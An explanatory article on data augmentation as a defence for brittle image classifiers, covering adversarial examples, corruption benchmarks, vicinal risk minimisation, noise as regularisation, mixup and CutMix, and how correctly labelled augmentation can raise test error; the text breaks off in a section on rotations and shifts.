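# Data augmentation as a defence for brittle image classifiers, and the risk of changing the true class

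## Brittle image classifiers and the idea of data augmentation

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one name from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "lorry". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which engineers fit to large collections of labelled pictures instead of writing rules by hand. Many of these networks score very well on ordinary test pictures but go wrong when somebody tilts, blurs or faintly retouches a picture that any person would still name correctly. A classifier is brittle if its answer changes when someone alters an image without changing its class. A common remedy is data augmentation, which means training on altered or generated images as well as the originals, so that the training set includes tilted and blurred pictures. The risk is that some alterations change what the picture shows, and the network then trains on a wrong label.

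### How a classifier learns, and what its test score measures

The program receives a picture as a list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel (three for a colour picture). The network passes these numbers through a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple cut-offs, governed by adjustable numbers called parameters. It outputs one probability for each class. If *x* is the picture, *θ* the parameters and *p_k(x; θ)* the probability for class *k*, the classifier's answer *f(x)* is the class with the largest *p_k*.

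Training starts from random parameters. For each picture *x* with label *y*, the program computes a loss, usually *L(θ, x, y)* = −log *p_y(x; θ)*, which is near zero when the labelled class gets a probability near one and grows as that probability falls. A procedure called backpropagation then works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and the program moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. After many passes through the training pictures, the network predicts the given label for most of them.

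A picture can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, so a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in 784 dimensions. The trained classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each class, and the decision boundary is the surface where it switches from one class to another. The training loss depends only on the classifier's outputs for the training pictures, so away from them the boundary can lie almost anywhere, including very close to a picture that the classifier gets right.

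Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test images, which researchers hold back from training. High clean accuracy means that most images from the same source fall on the correct side of the decision boundary, but it doesn't measure how far from the boundary they lie. It can also hide a network's reliance on accidental cues, such as a background or a fine surface pattern. Test and training images usually come from one collection, so a cue that goes with a class in the training images tends to go with it in the test images too, and relying on it doesn't lower the network's accuracy. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) attributes the brittleness of high-accuracy networks to this reliance: where several cues predict the class, training often settles on spurious ones that happen to separate the classes easily.

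Research in this field often uses three datasets. MNIST contains 70,000 handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, 10,000 of them for testing. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs at 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as ships, frogs and aeroplanes. ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li and collaborators began to build in 2007, grew to more than 14 million labelled photographs. Most experiments use a subset of it with 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. Researchers often try ideas on MNIST first because it is easy and needs little compute, but a result on digits may not carry over to photographs.

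### Geometric changes, degraded images and adversarial examples

The true class of an image *x*, written *c(x)*, is the class that careful human labellers would give it, even if its training label differs. A classifier *f* is brittle under an alteration *T* when *f(T(x))* differs from *f(x)* even though *c(T(x))* = *c(x)*. Researchers test for brittleness with quite different alterations, and the resulting scores are not interchangeable.

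**Geometric changes** move the content of a picture around. If someone photographs a dog with the phone held at a slant, the dog is the same but nearly every pixel value changes. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) found that the best networks of the time were vulnerable to simple rotations and shifts. A tester can measure this by averaging accuracy over random rotations and shifts, or by looking for the worst one. The second test is stricter, and it is feasible because only the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift vary. Thirty angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts make 750 copies of a picture, and the picture counts as correct only if the classifier gets all 750 right. Trying many copies matters because, as Engstrom and colleagues report, methods that follow the slope of the loss do not reliably find the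 worst rotation or shift.

Degraded images are photographs spoiled by ordinary causes, such as fog or a shaking hand. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test, ImageNet-C. It applies fifteen kinds of corruption to the ImageNet test photographs, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather effects, and digital faults such as heavy compression. Corruption robustness is average accuracy over these degraded images. Relative corruption robustness hardly changed between AlexNet, the leading network of 2012, and the much more accurate ResNet family of 2015. The newer networks made fewer mistakes on both clean and degraded images, but degradation still lowered their accuracy by about as much.

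*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C includes three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur but no rotations, shifts or objects hidden behind other objects. A good ImageNet-C score therefore does not show that a classifier can handle rotation, as in the slanted phone example.

**Adversarial examples** are images that someone has altered on purpose, within a set limit, so that the classifier errs. The best-known case is a photograph of a panda. After a change too faint to notice, the network's answer is "gibbon", as the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts. The picture comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who made it with a recipe called the fast gradient sign method:

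*x′* = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L(θ, x, y)*)

The attack uses backpropagation, as training does, but changes the image while holding the parameters fixed. The attacker calculates whether raising each pixel value would raise the loss, then shifts every value by the same small amount *ε* in whichever direction raises it. This takes a single round of backpropagation. One network of a type called maxout misclassified 89.4% of the images that Goodfellow's team altered in this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

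Their explanation was that neural networks behave too much like simple weighted sums. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of *n* pixel values, with weights of typical size *m*. Moving each value by *ε* in its worst direction shifts the score by *εmn*, which grows with the size of the picture even though each value moves by only *ε*. Random noise of the same size pushes some terms up and others down, so its typical effect grows only with the square root of *n*. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388, so on this simplified account the deliberate change is nearly 400 times as effective as random noise. That would explain how a network can tolerate random noise and remain open to attack, a combination that *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* also notes from earlier work.

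This kind of brittleness is measured by robust accuracy, which is accuracy on test images that an attacker has altered within a stated limit. On CIFAR-10, the usual limit lets each colour value move by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. A weak attack can overstate robust accuracy because a stronger one may succeed where it fails, and several proposed defences that looked strong were later broken by stronger attacks. The common answer to this problem is AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. It combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two follow the slope of the loss and adjust their own step size, a third looks for the nearest point across the decision boundary, and the fourth tries random square patches without using slopes. An image counts as correct only if the classifier withstands all four.

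A classifier that withstands one kind of image change may not withstand another. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* cites an argument that robustness to small added perturbations is unrelated to robustness to rotations and shifts, but objects that the work behind such claims compared only a few kinds of ordinary change. It is safer to check which change the researchers tested, and how large it was, when reading a claim of robustness.

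### Augmentation and its assumption

Basic augmentation takes a training picture *x* with label *y*, applies a transformation *T*, and trains the classifier on *T(x)* with the same label. The transformation might be a rotation, a crop, added noise or a change of contrast, and its strength is the size of the change, such as the angle of rotation or the share of the image cropped away. Other methods add new pictures that an image generator produces from a class name. Adversarial training uses the most damaging alteration that can be found within a limit. All these methods aim for invariance, which means that the classifier gives the same answer before and after the change.

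Nobody checks the altered copies, of which a large training run may produce hundreds of millions. The program gives each copy the label of the original image. The method therefore assumes that the transformation is label-preserving, meaning that *c(T(x))* = *c(x)*. If the copy belongs to another class, or to none, the transformation is label-changing. For example, a handwritten six turned upside down becomes a nine but keeps the label "six". The same half turn would be harmless for a photograph of a coin on a table, so whether a transformation is safe depends on the classes as well as on the transformation.

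Data augmentation may not protect a classifier much, even when the labels are correct. Engstrom and colleagues found that it gave relatively little robustness against rotations and shifts, and they had to add other techniques to improve on it significantly.

### From handwritten digits to AlexNet

Augmentation began as a way to make up for a shortage of training data, not as a defence. In the mid-1990s, the networks used to read handwritten digits had become too large for the available data, some of which also had to be set aside for testing. A network with too many parameters for its data can overfit, meaning it reproduces the labels of its training pictures but does not do well on new ones. In a 1995 comparison of digit-reading methods, Yann LeCun and colleagues used extra examples made by shifting, scaling and slanting existing digits. In 2003, Patrice Simard, Dave Steinkraus and John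 Platt added elastic distortions, which bend a digit as if it were drawn on rubber, imitating the wobble of a human hand.

AlexNet extended the practice to photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered it in the 2012 ImageNet competition, where the correct name was missing from its five best guesses for only 15.3% of the pictures, nearly eleven percentage points better than the runner-up. The network had 60 million parameters and 1.2 million training pictures, so overfitting was a serious danger. The team scaled each photograph, kept a central square of 256 by 256 pixels, and trained on random patches of 224 by 224 cut from it, half of them mirrored. The 32 possible offsets in each direction and two orientations gave 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 versions of each picture. The team also shifted the colours at random. The computer's main processor prepared the copies while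 the graphics cards trained the network, so the extra data added almost no training time.

These changes were mild. A patch of 224 by 224 keeps about 77% of the square it comes from, and a mirrored photograph of a dog still shows a dog. The versions also overlap so heavily that 2,048 of them carry far less information than 2,048 separate photographs would. The team measured success by clean accuracy. Using augmentation to protect a network against tilts, fog and attackers is more demanding and tends to require stronger transformations, which are more likely to make the copied label wrong.

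### Brittleness in 2026

The problem has persisted through more than a decade of larger networks and larger image collections. In September 2026, a team led by Biyu He at New York University, with Mugihiko Kato as first author, published a comparison of people with more than 200 neural networks in the journal *iScience*. According to dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, the team altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some became solid black silhouettes, while others kept only a surface pattern, such as fur without an outline, or filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which preserved inner detail but destroyed the overall contour. None of the networks reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all conditions, and they consistently did worse than people on silhouettes, as Deutschlandfunk's *Menschen sind noch deutlich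 besser in Bilderkennung als KI-Programme* (2026) also reports.

A network might fail on silhouettes merely because its training set held few of them. That explanation is less convincing for the team's follow-up experiment, which filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still easily named the cat or the butterfly, while most networks answered "crossword puzzle", "chain mail" or "nematode". Most of these wrong names fit the filling. According to dpa-AFX, networks trained on pictures together with text came closer to human accuracy overall, but lost that advantage when the object's overall shape was disrupted or shown alone.

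The result extends older work by Robert Geirhos, Matthias Bethge and their colleagues, described in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*. They made composite images, such as a cat's silhouette with the skin of an elephant. People almost always answered "cat", while four classification algorithms leaned towards "elephant". In a newer test, reported in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, five leading networks named the shape correctly in 35% of trials and the texture in 27% when only the outer contour conveyed the shape. People named the shape correctly in 87%. The experimenters told people which cue to name but took probabilities from the networks, so the exact gap between 35% and 87% deserves little weight. Even so, the networks' two scores combined fall well short of the human score for shape alone.

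Researchers disagree about whether "texture" is the right word for what the networks rely on. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) removed one kind of cue at a time and found that a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its performance after a filter smoothed away surface texture. It kept 83% when each picture was cut into a three-by-three grid and the pieces were shuffled. A six-by-six shuffle did the most damage to both networks and people, though people did better, keeping 76% of their accuracy. The study is good evidence against the simple claim that the networks rely on texture, but it does little to counter the evidence that they handle silhouettes poorly. A network that loses so little accuracy when the nine pieces are shuffled cannot depend much on the overall outline. Reliance on small local shapes would fit both these results and those on silhouettes.

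Researchers also disagree about whether different training pictures could fix this. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, a position paper by an employee of the company BrainChip, argues that the bias of purely feed-forward convolutional networks comes from their architecture and that neither more data nor augmentation will remove it. However, *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that networks trained on images adjusted to follow the development of human sight reached the human range on composites like the elephant-skinned cat, where children aged four to six choose the shape 88% of the time. This is evidence against the broad form of Kayyam's claim because the preference for shape came from changing the training, although preferring shape on composites from 16 categories is a narrower achievement than reliable recognition.

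## How training on altered copies smooths the decision boundary

Changing the training pictures affects a classifier through the quantity that training minimises. Ordinary training looks for the parameters *θ* with the lowest average loss over the *n* original pictures:

*R(θ)* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)*

Data augmentation replaces the loss at each picture with an average loss over its altered copies, all of which keep the label *yᵢ*:

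*R*_aug*(θ)* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ E_T[*L(θ, T(xᵢ), yᵢ)*]

Here E_T stands for the average over random choices of the transformation *T*. In practice, the program draws one random transformation each time a picture comes up instead of computing the full average. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019) point out in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* that the resulting parameter updates match, on average, those the full formula would give.

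Under the first formula, the loss may be almost zero even when the decision boundary is very close to *xᵢ*. Under the second, a boundary that close would put some copies of *xᵢ* on the wrong side, where the loss is large. Training can reduce that loss by moving the boundary away from *xᵢ* or by making the probabilities change more gradually around it.

### From points to neighbourhoods

In 2000, Chapelle, Weston and colleagues, in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, gave this idea a general form, developing a proposal by their co-author Vladimir Vapnik. Ordinary training treats the data as *n* isolated points, each with a share 1/*n* of the probability. Vicinal risk minimisation spreads each point's share over a neighbourhood, described by a probability distribution *Pᵢ*, and gives the whole neighbourhood the label of the point:

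*R*_vic*(θ)* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ ∫ *L(θ, x, yᵢ)* d*Pᵢ(x)*

If *Pᵢ* is the distribution of the altered copies *T(xᵢ)*, this is the same as the augmented objective. Random noise gives a round neighbourhood, while small rotations and shifts give one stretched in the directions they move the image. A neighbourhood of zero width gives ordinary training.

Suppose that the decision boundary is straight and that the loss is 1 for a misclassified picture and 0 for a correctly classified one. A picture on the correct side then has no loss, however close it lies to the boundary. If the picture is instead spread into a Gaussian cloud with standard deviation *σ*, its loss becomes the share of the cloud that lies across the boundary. That share is 50% for a picture on the boundary, 16% at a distance of *σ*, 2.3% at 2*σ* and 0.13% at 3*σ*. The loss now falls gradually with distance from the boundary instead of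 dropping suddenly at it. Chapelle and colleagues show that, in general, blurring the data with a Gaussian has exactly the same effect as blurring the loss and leaving the data unchanged.

Even very narrow neighbourhoods affect which boundary is chosen. If one straight boundary can separate two classes, then usually many can, and counting mistakes cannot distinguish between them because they all make none. Chapelle and colleagues cite a proof by Simon Tong and Daphne Koller that, as *σ* shrinks towards zero, the best boundary under the vicinal objective approaches the one farthest from the nearest examples. Support vector machines, a standard method of the period, are designed to find that boundary directly.

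Chapelle's team also tested the method on telling handwritten ones from other digits. Trained on 250 ones and 250 other digits, a support vector machine misclassified 3.34% of the test digits. A vicinal classifier misclassified 2.79%, or 2.54% when the width of each neighbourhood depended on how close other examples lay. This improved clean accuracy on an easy task, but the team did not test whether the classifier had become less brittle. They also admitted that they lacked a full theory of why the method worked. *Generalization Bounds for Vicinal Risk Minimization Principle* (2018) later proved bounds on the method's error that support Vapnik's original argument.

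### Small noise as a penalty on slope

For small random noise, a short calculation shows what the averaging does. Let *s(x)* be a classifier's numerical score, with a positive score meaning class +1 and a negative score meaning class −1, and let the loss be the squared error (*s(x)* − *y*)². Add to every pixel value an independent random amount with mean zero and variance *σ²*, and write *ε* for the list of these amounts. When the noise is small, the score of the noisy picture is approximately

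*s(x + ε)* ≈ *s(x)* + *ε* · ∇*s(x)* + ½ *ε*ᵀ*H(x)ε*

The slope ∇*s(x)* lists how fast the score changes with each pixel value, and *H(x)* is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope itself changes. Next, subtract *y*, square the result and average over the noise. Terms with a single factor of *ε* vanish because the noise has mean zero, and products of noise from two different pixels vanish because the amounts are independent. Keeping everything up to order *σ²* leaves

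E[(*s(x + ε)* − *y*)²] ≈ (*s(x)* − *y*)² + *σ²*‖∇*s(x)*‖² + *σ²*(*s(x)* − *y*) tr *H(x)*

where tr *H(x)* is the sum of the second derivatives, one for each pixel value.

The last term is awkward because it can be negative without limit, so a program that minimised this expression directly could go badly wrong. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that, for the purposes of training, the extra terms reduce to a form with first derivatives only, which can never be negative. The reason is that a score that minimises squared error over plentiful data equals the average label at each *x*, to a first approximation. The difference *s(x)* − *y* then averages out to nearly zero, and the last term becomes negligible for small *σ*. What remains is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on slope:

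(*s(x)* − *y*)² + *σ²*‖∇*s(x)*‖²

Adding a penalty of this kind to prevent rough solutions is called Tikhonov regularisation. If the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, *s(x)* = *w · x*, its slope is *w* everywhere. It has no curvature, so the formula is exact and the penalty is *σ²*‖*w*‖². Statisticians had long used this penalty under the name ridge regression, which Chapelle and colleagues also derive as a special case of their method.

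Most image classifiers use the logarithmic loss instead of squared error. For a weighted sum with two classes, the same expansion gives a penalty of ½*σ²p*(1 − *p*)‖*w*‖², where *p* is the probability of one of the classes. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 on the decision boundary, where *p* is 0.5, and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99. Noise therefore penalises a steep slope about 25 times as heavily for a picture on the boundary as for one classified with 99% confidence.

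A small example shows how the penalty selects between classifiers. Let each "picture" consist of two numbers, a sturdy feature *x₁* = *y* and a fragile feature *x₂* = 0.1*y*, where the label *y* is +1 or −1. Either feature alone determines the class, but a much smaller disturbance reverses the sign of *x₂*. The weights (0, 10) use only the fragile feature and give 10 × 0.1*y* = *y*. The weights (1, 0) use only the sturdy feature and also give *y*. Both fit the data exactly, so ordinary training gives no basis for choosing between them. The table shows the effect of adding noise of standard deviation 0.1 and, separately, of shifting *x₂* by −0.2 for an example with *y* = +1.

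| Weights | Squared error without noise | Penalty from noise | Score after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | 0 | 0.01 × 100 = 1 | −1 (wrong class) |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | +1 |
| (0.98, 0.098) | 0.0001 | 0.0097 | +0.97 |

The weights in the last row minimise error and penalty together. They use both features in proportion to their size, which makes the slope gentler but adds a tiny error on the original data. Weights (0, 10) misclassify about 16% of the noisy copies, while weights (1, 0) misclassify almost none.

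The choice of noise matters as much as its amount. If the noise affected only *x₁*, the penalty would be *σ²w₁²*. This would be zero for the fragile weights (0, 10) and 0.01 for the sturdy weights (1, 0), so augmentation would favour the more brittle classifier. A rotation by a small random angle also moves a picture in one direction, *t(x)*, in the space of images. To a first approximation, it adds the penalty *σ²*(*t(x)* · ∇*s(x)*)², where *σ* is now the standard deviation of the angle. Small rotations therefore flatten the score in that direction but do not limit its steepness in other directions. In 1992, Patrice Simard and colleagues built a method called Tangent-Prop that adds such a penalty directly to the loss, without making any copies.

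This holds only for small changes. A 90-degree rotation moves an image far from the original in pixel space, so the slope of the score at the original is little help in predicting the score of the rotated copy.

### Lower variance, and the bias that can replace it

Larger transformations need a different argument. Chen and colleagues analyse how augmentation affects the variance and bias of a training method. Variance measures how much a network's parameters would change if it were trained on another random sample of pictures. Bias is the error that would remain even after averaging over many such samples.

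They consider sets of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as rotations or mirror reflections. The set of all versions of one picture is its orbit, so under mirroring the orbit consists of the picture and its mirror image. Let *h(x)* be any quantity computed from a picture, such as its loss, and let *h̄(x)* be the average of *h* over the orbit. If the transformed pictures follow the same distribution as the originals, *h* and *h̄* have the same mean, and the variance splits in two:

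Var *h(X)* = Var *h̄(X)* + E[Var_T *h(T(X))*]

Suppose one image and its mirrored copy have losses of 1 and 3, and another image and its copy have losses of 5 and 7. The mean loss is 4 and the variance is 5. Averaging within each pair gives 2 and 6, which keeps the mean at 4 but lowers the variance to 4 by removing the variance of 1 within pairs. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) explains that augmentation removes the variation within orbits, which are the pairs in this example, and leaves the variation between them. Chen and colleagues prove that averaging an estimate in this way leaves its bias unchanged and never increases its variance.

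Their small experiment fits the argument. They trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 fifteen times each without augmentation, with random mirroring, and with both random mirroring and random crops. Augmentation raised clean accuracy, and raised it more when they used only half of the training pictures, where variance should matter most.

The argument fails when the transformed pictures do not follow the original distribution. Suppose, in an example adapted from Chen and colleagues, that somebody estimates a mean from *n* measurements, each with variance 1, and augments the data by adding the negative of every measurement. The augmented average is always zero, which is exactly right if the true mean is zero. If the true mean is 0.5, the estimate has no variance but is always wrong by 0.5, a squared error of 0.25. The plain average has an expected squared error of 1/*n*. Augmentation therefore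 reduces the expected error with fewer than four measurements, makes no difference to it with four, and increases it with five or more. The harm grows with more data, because the variance that augmentation removes shrinks while the bias stays the same.

For the general case, Chen and colleagues show that the change in mean squared error lies within Δ of −*V*, where *V* is the variance that averaging removes. The size of Δ depends mainly on how much the transformation shifts the distribution of the estimate, measured by how much probability has to move and how far. The theorem guarantees an improvement only if *V* is larger than Δ.

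The guarantee requires the altered pictures to follow the same distribution as the pictures the classifier will be used on, as well as to have correct labels. Turning a photograph of a dog upside down preserves its label, but upside-down photographs of dogs are rare, so a training set in which half the dogs are upside down has the wrong distribution. The network then fits pictures it will rarely be given, and possibly fits ordinary ones less well. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* reports that Xu and colleagues tried to remedy this on CIFAR by training on a mixture of altered and unaltered pictures and then finishing on unaltered pictures alone, which improved performance.

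Chen's theory also leaves out some common methods, such as adding noise. Transforming the noisy copies cannot undo the noise, and Chen and colleagues state that adding noise cannot leave a distribution exactly unchanged. They treat it as a separate technique that helps through smoothing.

### How many copies a margin needs

Neither the slope penalty nor the variance argument guarantees any particular distance between the boundary and the data. The margin of a classifier is the smallest distance from any training picture to the decision boundary, so an attacker who moves a training picture by less than the margin cannot change the classifier's answer. In *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?* (2019), Rajput, Feng and colleagues ask how many altered copies are needed to guarantee a margin. They mostly study straight boundaries between two classes, and they assume that training may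 return the worst boundary that classifies the originals and the copies correctly, which is the one closest to the original data.

Rajput and colleagues prove that guaranteeing a positive margin in a space with *d* dimensions requires at least *d* + 1 added points, or 785 for greyscale pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. Exactly *d* + 1 points can be enough for the best possible margin, but only if whoever places them already knows where the best boundary lies. Ordinary augmentation makes copies near existing pictures without that knowledge. For copies within any fixed distance of the originals, the researchers construct datasets that need at least as many copies as there are training pictures. They place the pictures of one class along a steep parabola. If even one picture has no copy, a straight line can touch the parabola at that picture, with a margin of zero, without touching any other picture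 or copy.

Random noise does less well still. Suppose that each copy lies at a distance *r* from its original, in a random direction, and that there are *N* copies in total. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the guaranteed margin is no larger than

*r* × √[(2 ln *N* + 2 ln(1/*δ*)) / *d*]

With a million copies and *δ* = 0.01, the margin is at most 22% of *r* for pictures with 784 pixels, and at most 1.6% for colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. Making more copies hardly helps, because *N* appears only inside a logarithm. *N* would have to exceed 10⁴⁰ before the bound allowed a margin of half of *r* in 784 dimensions. As in Goodfellow's account of adversarial examples, random changes to many pixels largely cancel out, so a noisy copy far from its original has usually moved only slightly towards the other class.

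Stronger noise solves this problem, up to a point. If the best possible margin is *γ*, Rajput and colleagues show that the copies can lie about *γ*√(*d*/ln *N*) away, much farther than *γ*, and a straight boundary will still separate the classes with high probability. *N* is now the number of copies of each picture. With roughly *d*² copies of each picture at that distance, any boundary that fits them all has a margin of at least a fixed fraction of *γ*, slightly less than a quarter. If the noise goes much farther than √*d* times *γ*, copies of the two classes mix so much that no straight boundary can separate them. For a training set of 60,000 pictures, the size of MNIST's, *d*² copies of each would total about 37 billion, ignoring constant factors, and it is an open question whether fewer would be enough.

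These discouraging numbers describe the worst boundary that fits the data. Real training does not search for that boundary, and the slope penalty already steers it towards better ones. Rajput and colleagues extend their results to some curved boundaries, those of classifiers that give one label to all points lying between nearby examples of a class. The extension does not cover crops, mirror images or rotations, which can move a picture arbitrarily far in pixel terms. The results suggest that fitting many noisy copies correctly is weak evidence that a classifier is safe against a deliberately chosen change.

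Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, give a more favourable theoretical account of copies near the original. A small change to a network's input can have the same effect on its output as a small change to its parameters. So if the loss stays low for every small change to the pictures, it also stays low for a corresponding range of small changes to the parameters. Researchers call such a solution a flat minimum, and an existing theorem links flatness to a tighter bound on the error for new kinds of pictures. In tests with five elaborate augmentation methods, those that often produced copies close to the original tended to improve robustness consistently, whereas those that produced almost none rarely did.

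Comparing five methods that also differ in many other ways can't show why some worked better. The proof doesn't cover every kind of augmentation, because it assumes that copies can appear anywhere within some distance of the original, which is true of added noise but not of rotation alone. It also compares only the least flat solutions that fit the data with and without augmentation, and it doesn't rule out that these are equally flat.

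### Blending pictures with mixup and CutMix

The methods so far keep the label fixed while the picture changes. Mixup, which Hongyi Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2017, changes both. It takes two training pictures *xᵢ* and *xⱼ*, draws a random number *λ* between 0 and 1, and trains on

*x̃* = *λxᵢ* + (1 − *λ*)*xⱼ*, with the target *ỹ* = *λyᵢ* + (1 − *λ*)*yⱼ*

Each label is a list with a 1 for the right class and a 0 for every other, so the blended target is a soft label, which spreads probability over several classes. The program usually draws *λ* from a beta distribution, whose setting determines whether most blends are nearly pure or close to half and half. Suppose *xᵢ* is a picture of a cat, *xⱼ* is a picture of a dog and *λ* = 0.7. A pixel with brightness 200 in the cat picture and 100 in the dog picture becomes 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170, and the target is 70% cat and 30% dog.

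CutMix, which Sangdoo Yun and colleagues introduced in 2019, pastes a rectangle from one picture into another instead of laying one over the other like a double exposure. If *M* is a mask with the value 1 where the first picture stays and 0 inside the rectangle, then

*x̃* = *M* ⊙ *xᵢ* + (1 − *M*) ⊙ *xⱼ*, with the target *ỹ* = *λyᵢ* + (1 − *λ*)*yⱼ*

The sign ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel, and *λ* is the share of the area that the first picture keeps. A square of 112 by 112 pixels covers a quarter of a picture of 224 by 224. Pasting a square of that size from a dog picture into a cat picture gives a target of 75% cat and 25% dog. Every pixel comes from a real photograph, so local detail stays sharp, but the pasted rectangle may contain only grass.

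Soft labels penalise abrupt changes in the network's prediction. For the mixup example, the loss is −0.7 log *p*_cat − 0.3 log *p*_dog, which reaches its minimum of about 0.61 when the network predicts 70% cat and 30% dog. A prediction of 99% cat and 1% dog gives a loss of 1.39, more than twice the minimum. As *λ* falls from 1 to 0, the blend moves in a straight line from the cat to the dog and the target changes at a constant rate. A network that jumped from near-certain "cat" to near-certain "dog" at the halfway point would have a higher loss than necessary at almost every blend. Under CutMix, the target changes in proportion to the pasted area, so a network that relied on one small spot would often predict the wrong proportions.

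Mixup fits the vicinal framework of Chapelle and colleagues, which allows any reasonable estimate of the joint distribution of images and labels. However, its neighbourhoods are the lines between training examples, and it constrains the classifier only along those lines. In the example with the sturdy and fragile features, a weighted sum that fits the two original points exactly also fits every blend of them exactly. The weights (0, 10) and (1, 0) both fit, so under squared error mixup alone gives no reason to choose the sturdy feature, whereas adding noise does. This is a limit of the argument rather than proof that mixup fails in practice, because real networks are not weighted sums and real datasets have many more lines in many more directions. Mixup's soft label can also be wrong, for example when a blend of two classes looks like a third.

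### Correct labels and higher test error

Adding correctly labelled training examples can raise a model's error on ordinary test data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) proves that this can happen even when the labels contain no noise and a perfectly accurate and robust solution exists.

The setting is linear regression with more parameters than the data can determine. Many sets of weights then fit the training data exactly, and the method returns the one with the smallest norm ‖*w*‖. The paper's simplest example has three inputs and one training point, (0, 0, 1), which determines only the third weight. The data contain no information about the first two weights, so the method sets them to zero. If their true values are 1 and 0, the first fitted weight is too low by 1 and the second is correct.

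If we now add the point (1, 1, 0) with its correct value, 1 + 0 = 1, the first two weights must add up to 1. The smallest pair that does so is (½, ½). The first weight's error falls from 1 to ½, but the second weight, which was exactly right, is now wrong by ½.

Whether this is a net gain depends on the test data. Suppose the first two inputs vary independently around zero, with variances 1 and *v*. The new point changes the expected squared error from 1 to (1 + *v*)/4. If both inputs vary equally (*v* = 1), the error falls to 0.5. At *v* = 3 it stays at 1, and at *v* = 10 it rises to 2.75. The extra point was correct, but it only fixed the sum of two weights. The preference for small weights split that sum evenly, which introduced an error in the second input's weight that matters more as *v* grows.

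The general theorem of Raghunathan and colleagues separates the gain from the cost. Let the vector *a* be the part of the true weights that the added data newly determine, and let *b* be the part that stays undetermined. If Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances of the inputs, then the error falls by

*a*ᵀΣ*a* + 2*b*ᵀΣ*a*

The first term is never negative, but the second can be. In the example with *v* = 10, *a* is (½, ½) and *b* is (½, −½), so the terms are 2.75 and −4.5, and the error rises by 1.75. Augmentation cannot raise the error if the inputs vary equally and independently in all directions, or if the augmented data determine every weight, because the second term is then zero. The theorem is compatible with the variance result of Chen and colleagues because they assume that transformed data follow the original distribution, while Raghunathan's team assumes only that the right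 answer stays the same.

Another example is closer to ordinary augmentation. The true function is a staircase, and a few training points lie along it. A curve-fitting method that prefers low curvature draws a nearly straight line through them, which follows the overall rise well. Augmentation then adds points slightly to the left and right of each original, with the same correct value as that original. To fit them, the curve has to be flat around each training point. It now follows the individual steps, but it bends so much that it departs from the overall trend and misses badly in regions with little data. More training data would reduce the problem by covering more of the staircase.

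Something similar may happen in neural networks. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues obtained 95.2% clean accuracy with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training, whose alterations were too small to change what a picture shows. The gap narrowed as they used more labelled pictures, as their explanation predicts, whereas an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness would persist however much data there was. Still, a proof about weighted sums does not show that the same mechanism operates in a deep network. Random rotations and shifts raised clean accuracy slightly, from 94.6% to 95.1%, so training on altered copies does not always reduce it.

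The theory also suggests a remedy called robust self-training, which other researchers had already proposed. First, a classifier trained in the standard way labels many unlabelled pictures. A second classifier then trains on the original and newly labelled pictures, together with altered copies of both. The extra pictures keep the second classifier's answers close to the first's across the whole range of inputs, so fitting the altered copies cannot distort the overall trend. The team proves that, in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training never raises the ordinary error above that of standard training. On CIFAR-10, with 500,000 unlabelled pictures, the method raised the clean accuracy of adversarial training from 87.3% to 91.8% and its robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. Its clean accuracy was still 4.6 points below the 96.4% that standard training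 reached with the same extra pictures.

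## Rotating, shifting and cropping

To make a rotated and shifted copy of a training picture, the program draws an angle *θ* and two shifts, *δu* and *δv*, at random from ranges that somebody has chosen in advance. If *u* and *v* are a point's horizontal and vertical distances from the centre of the picture, its new position is

*u′* = *u* cos *θ* − *v* sin *θ* + *δu*

*v′* = *u* sin *θ* + *v* cos *θ* + *δv*

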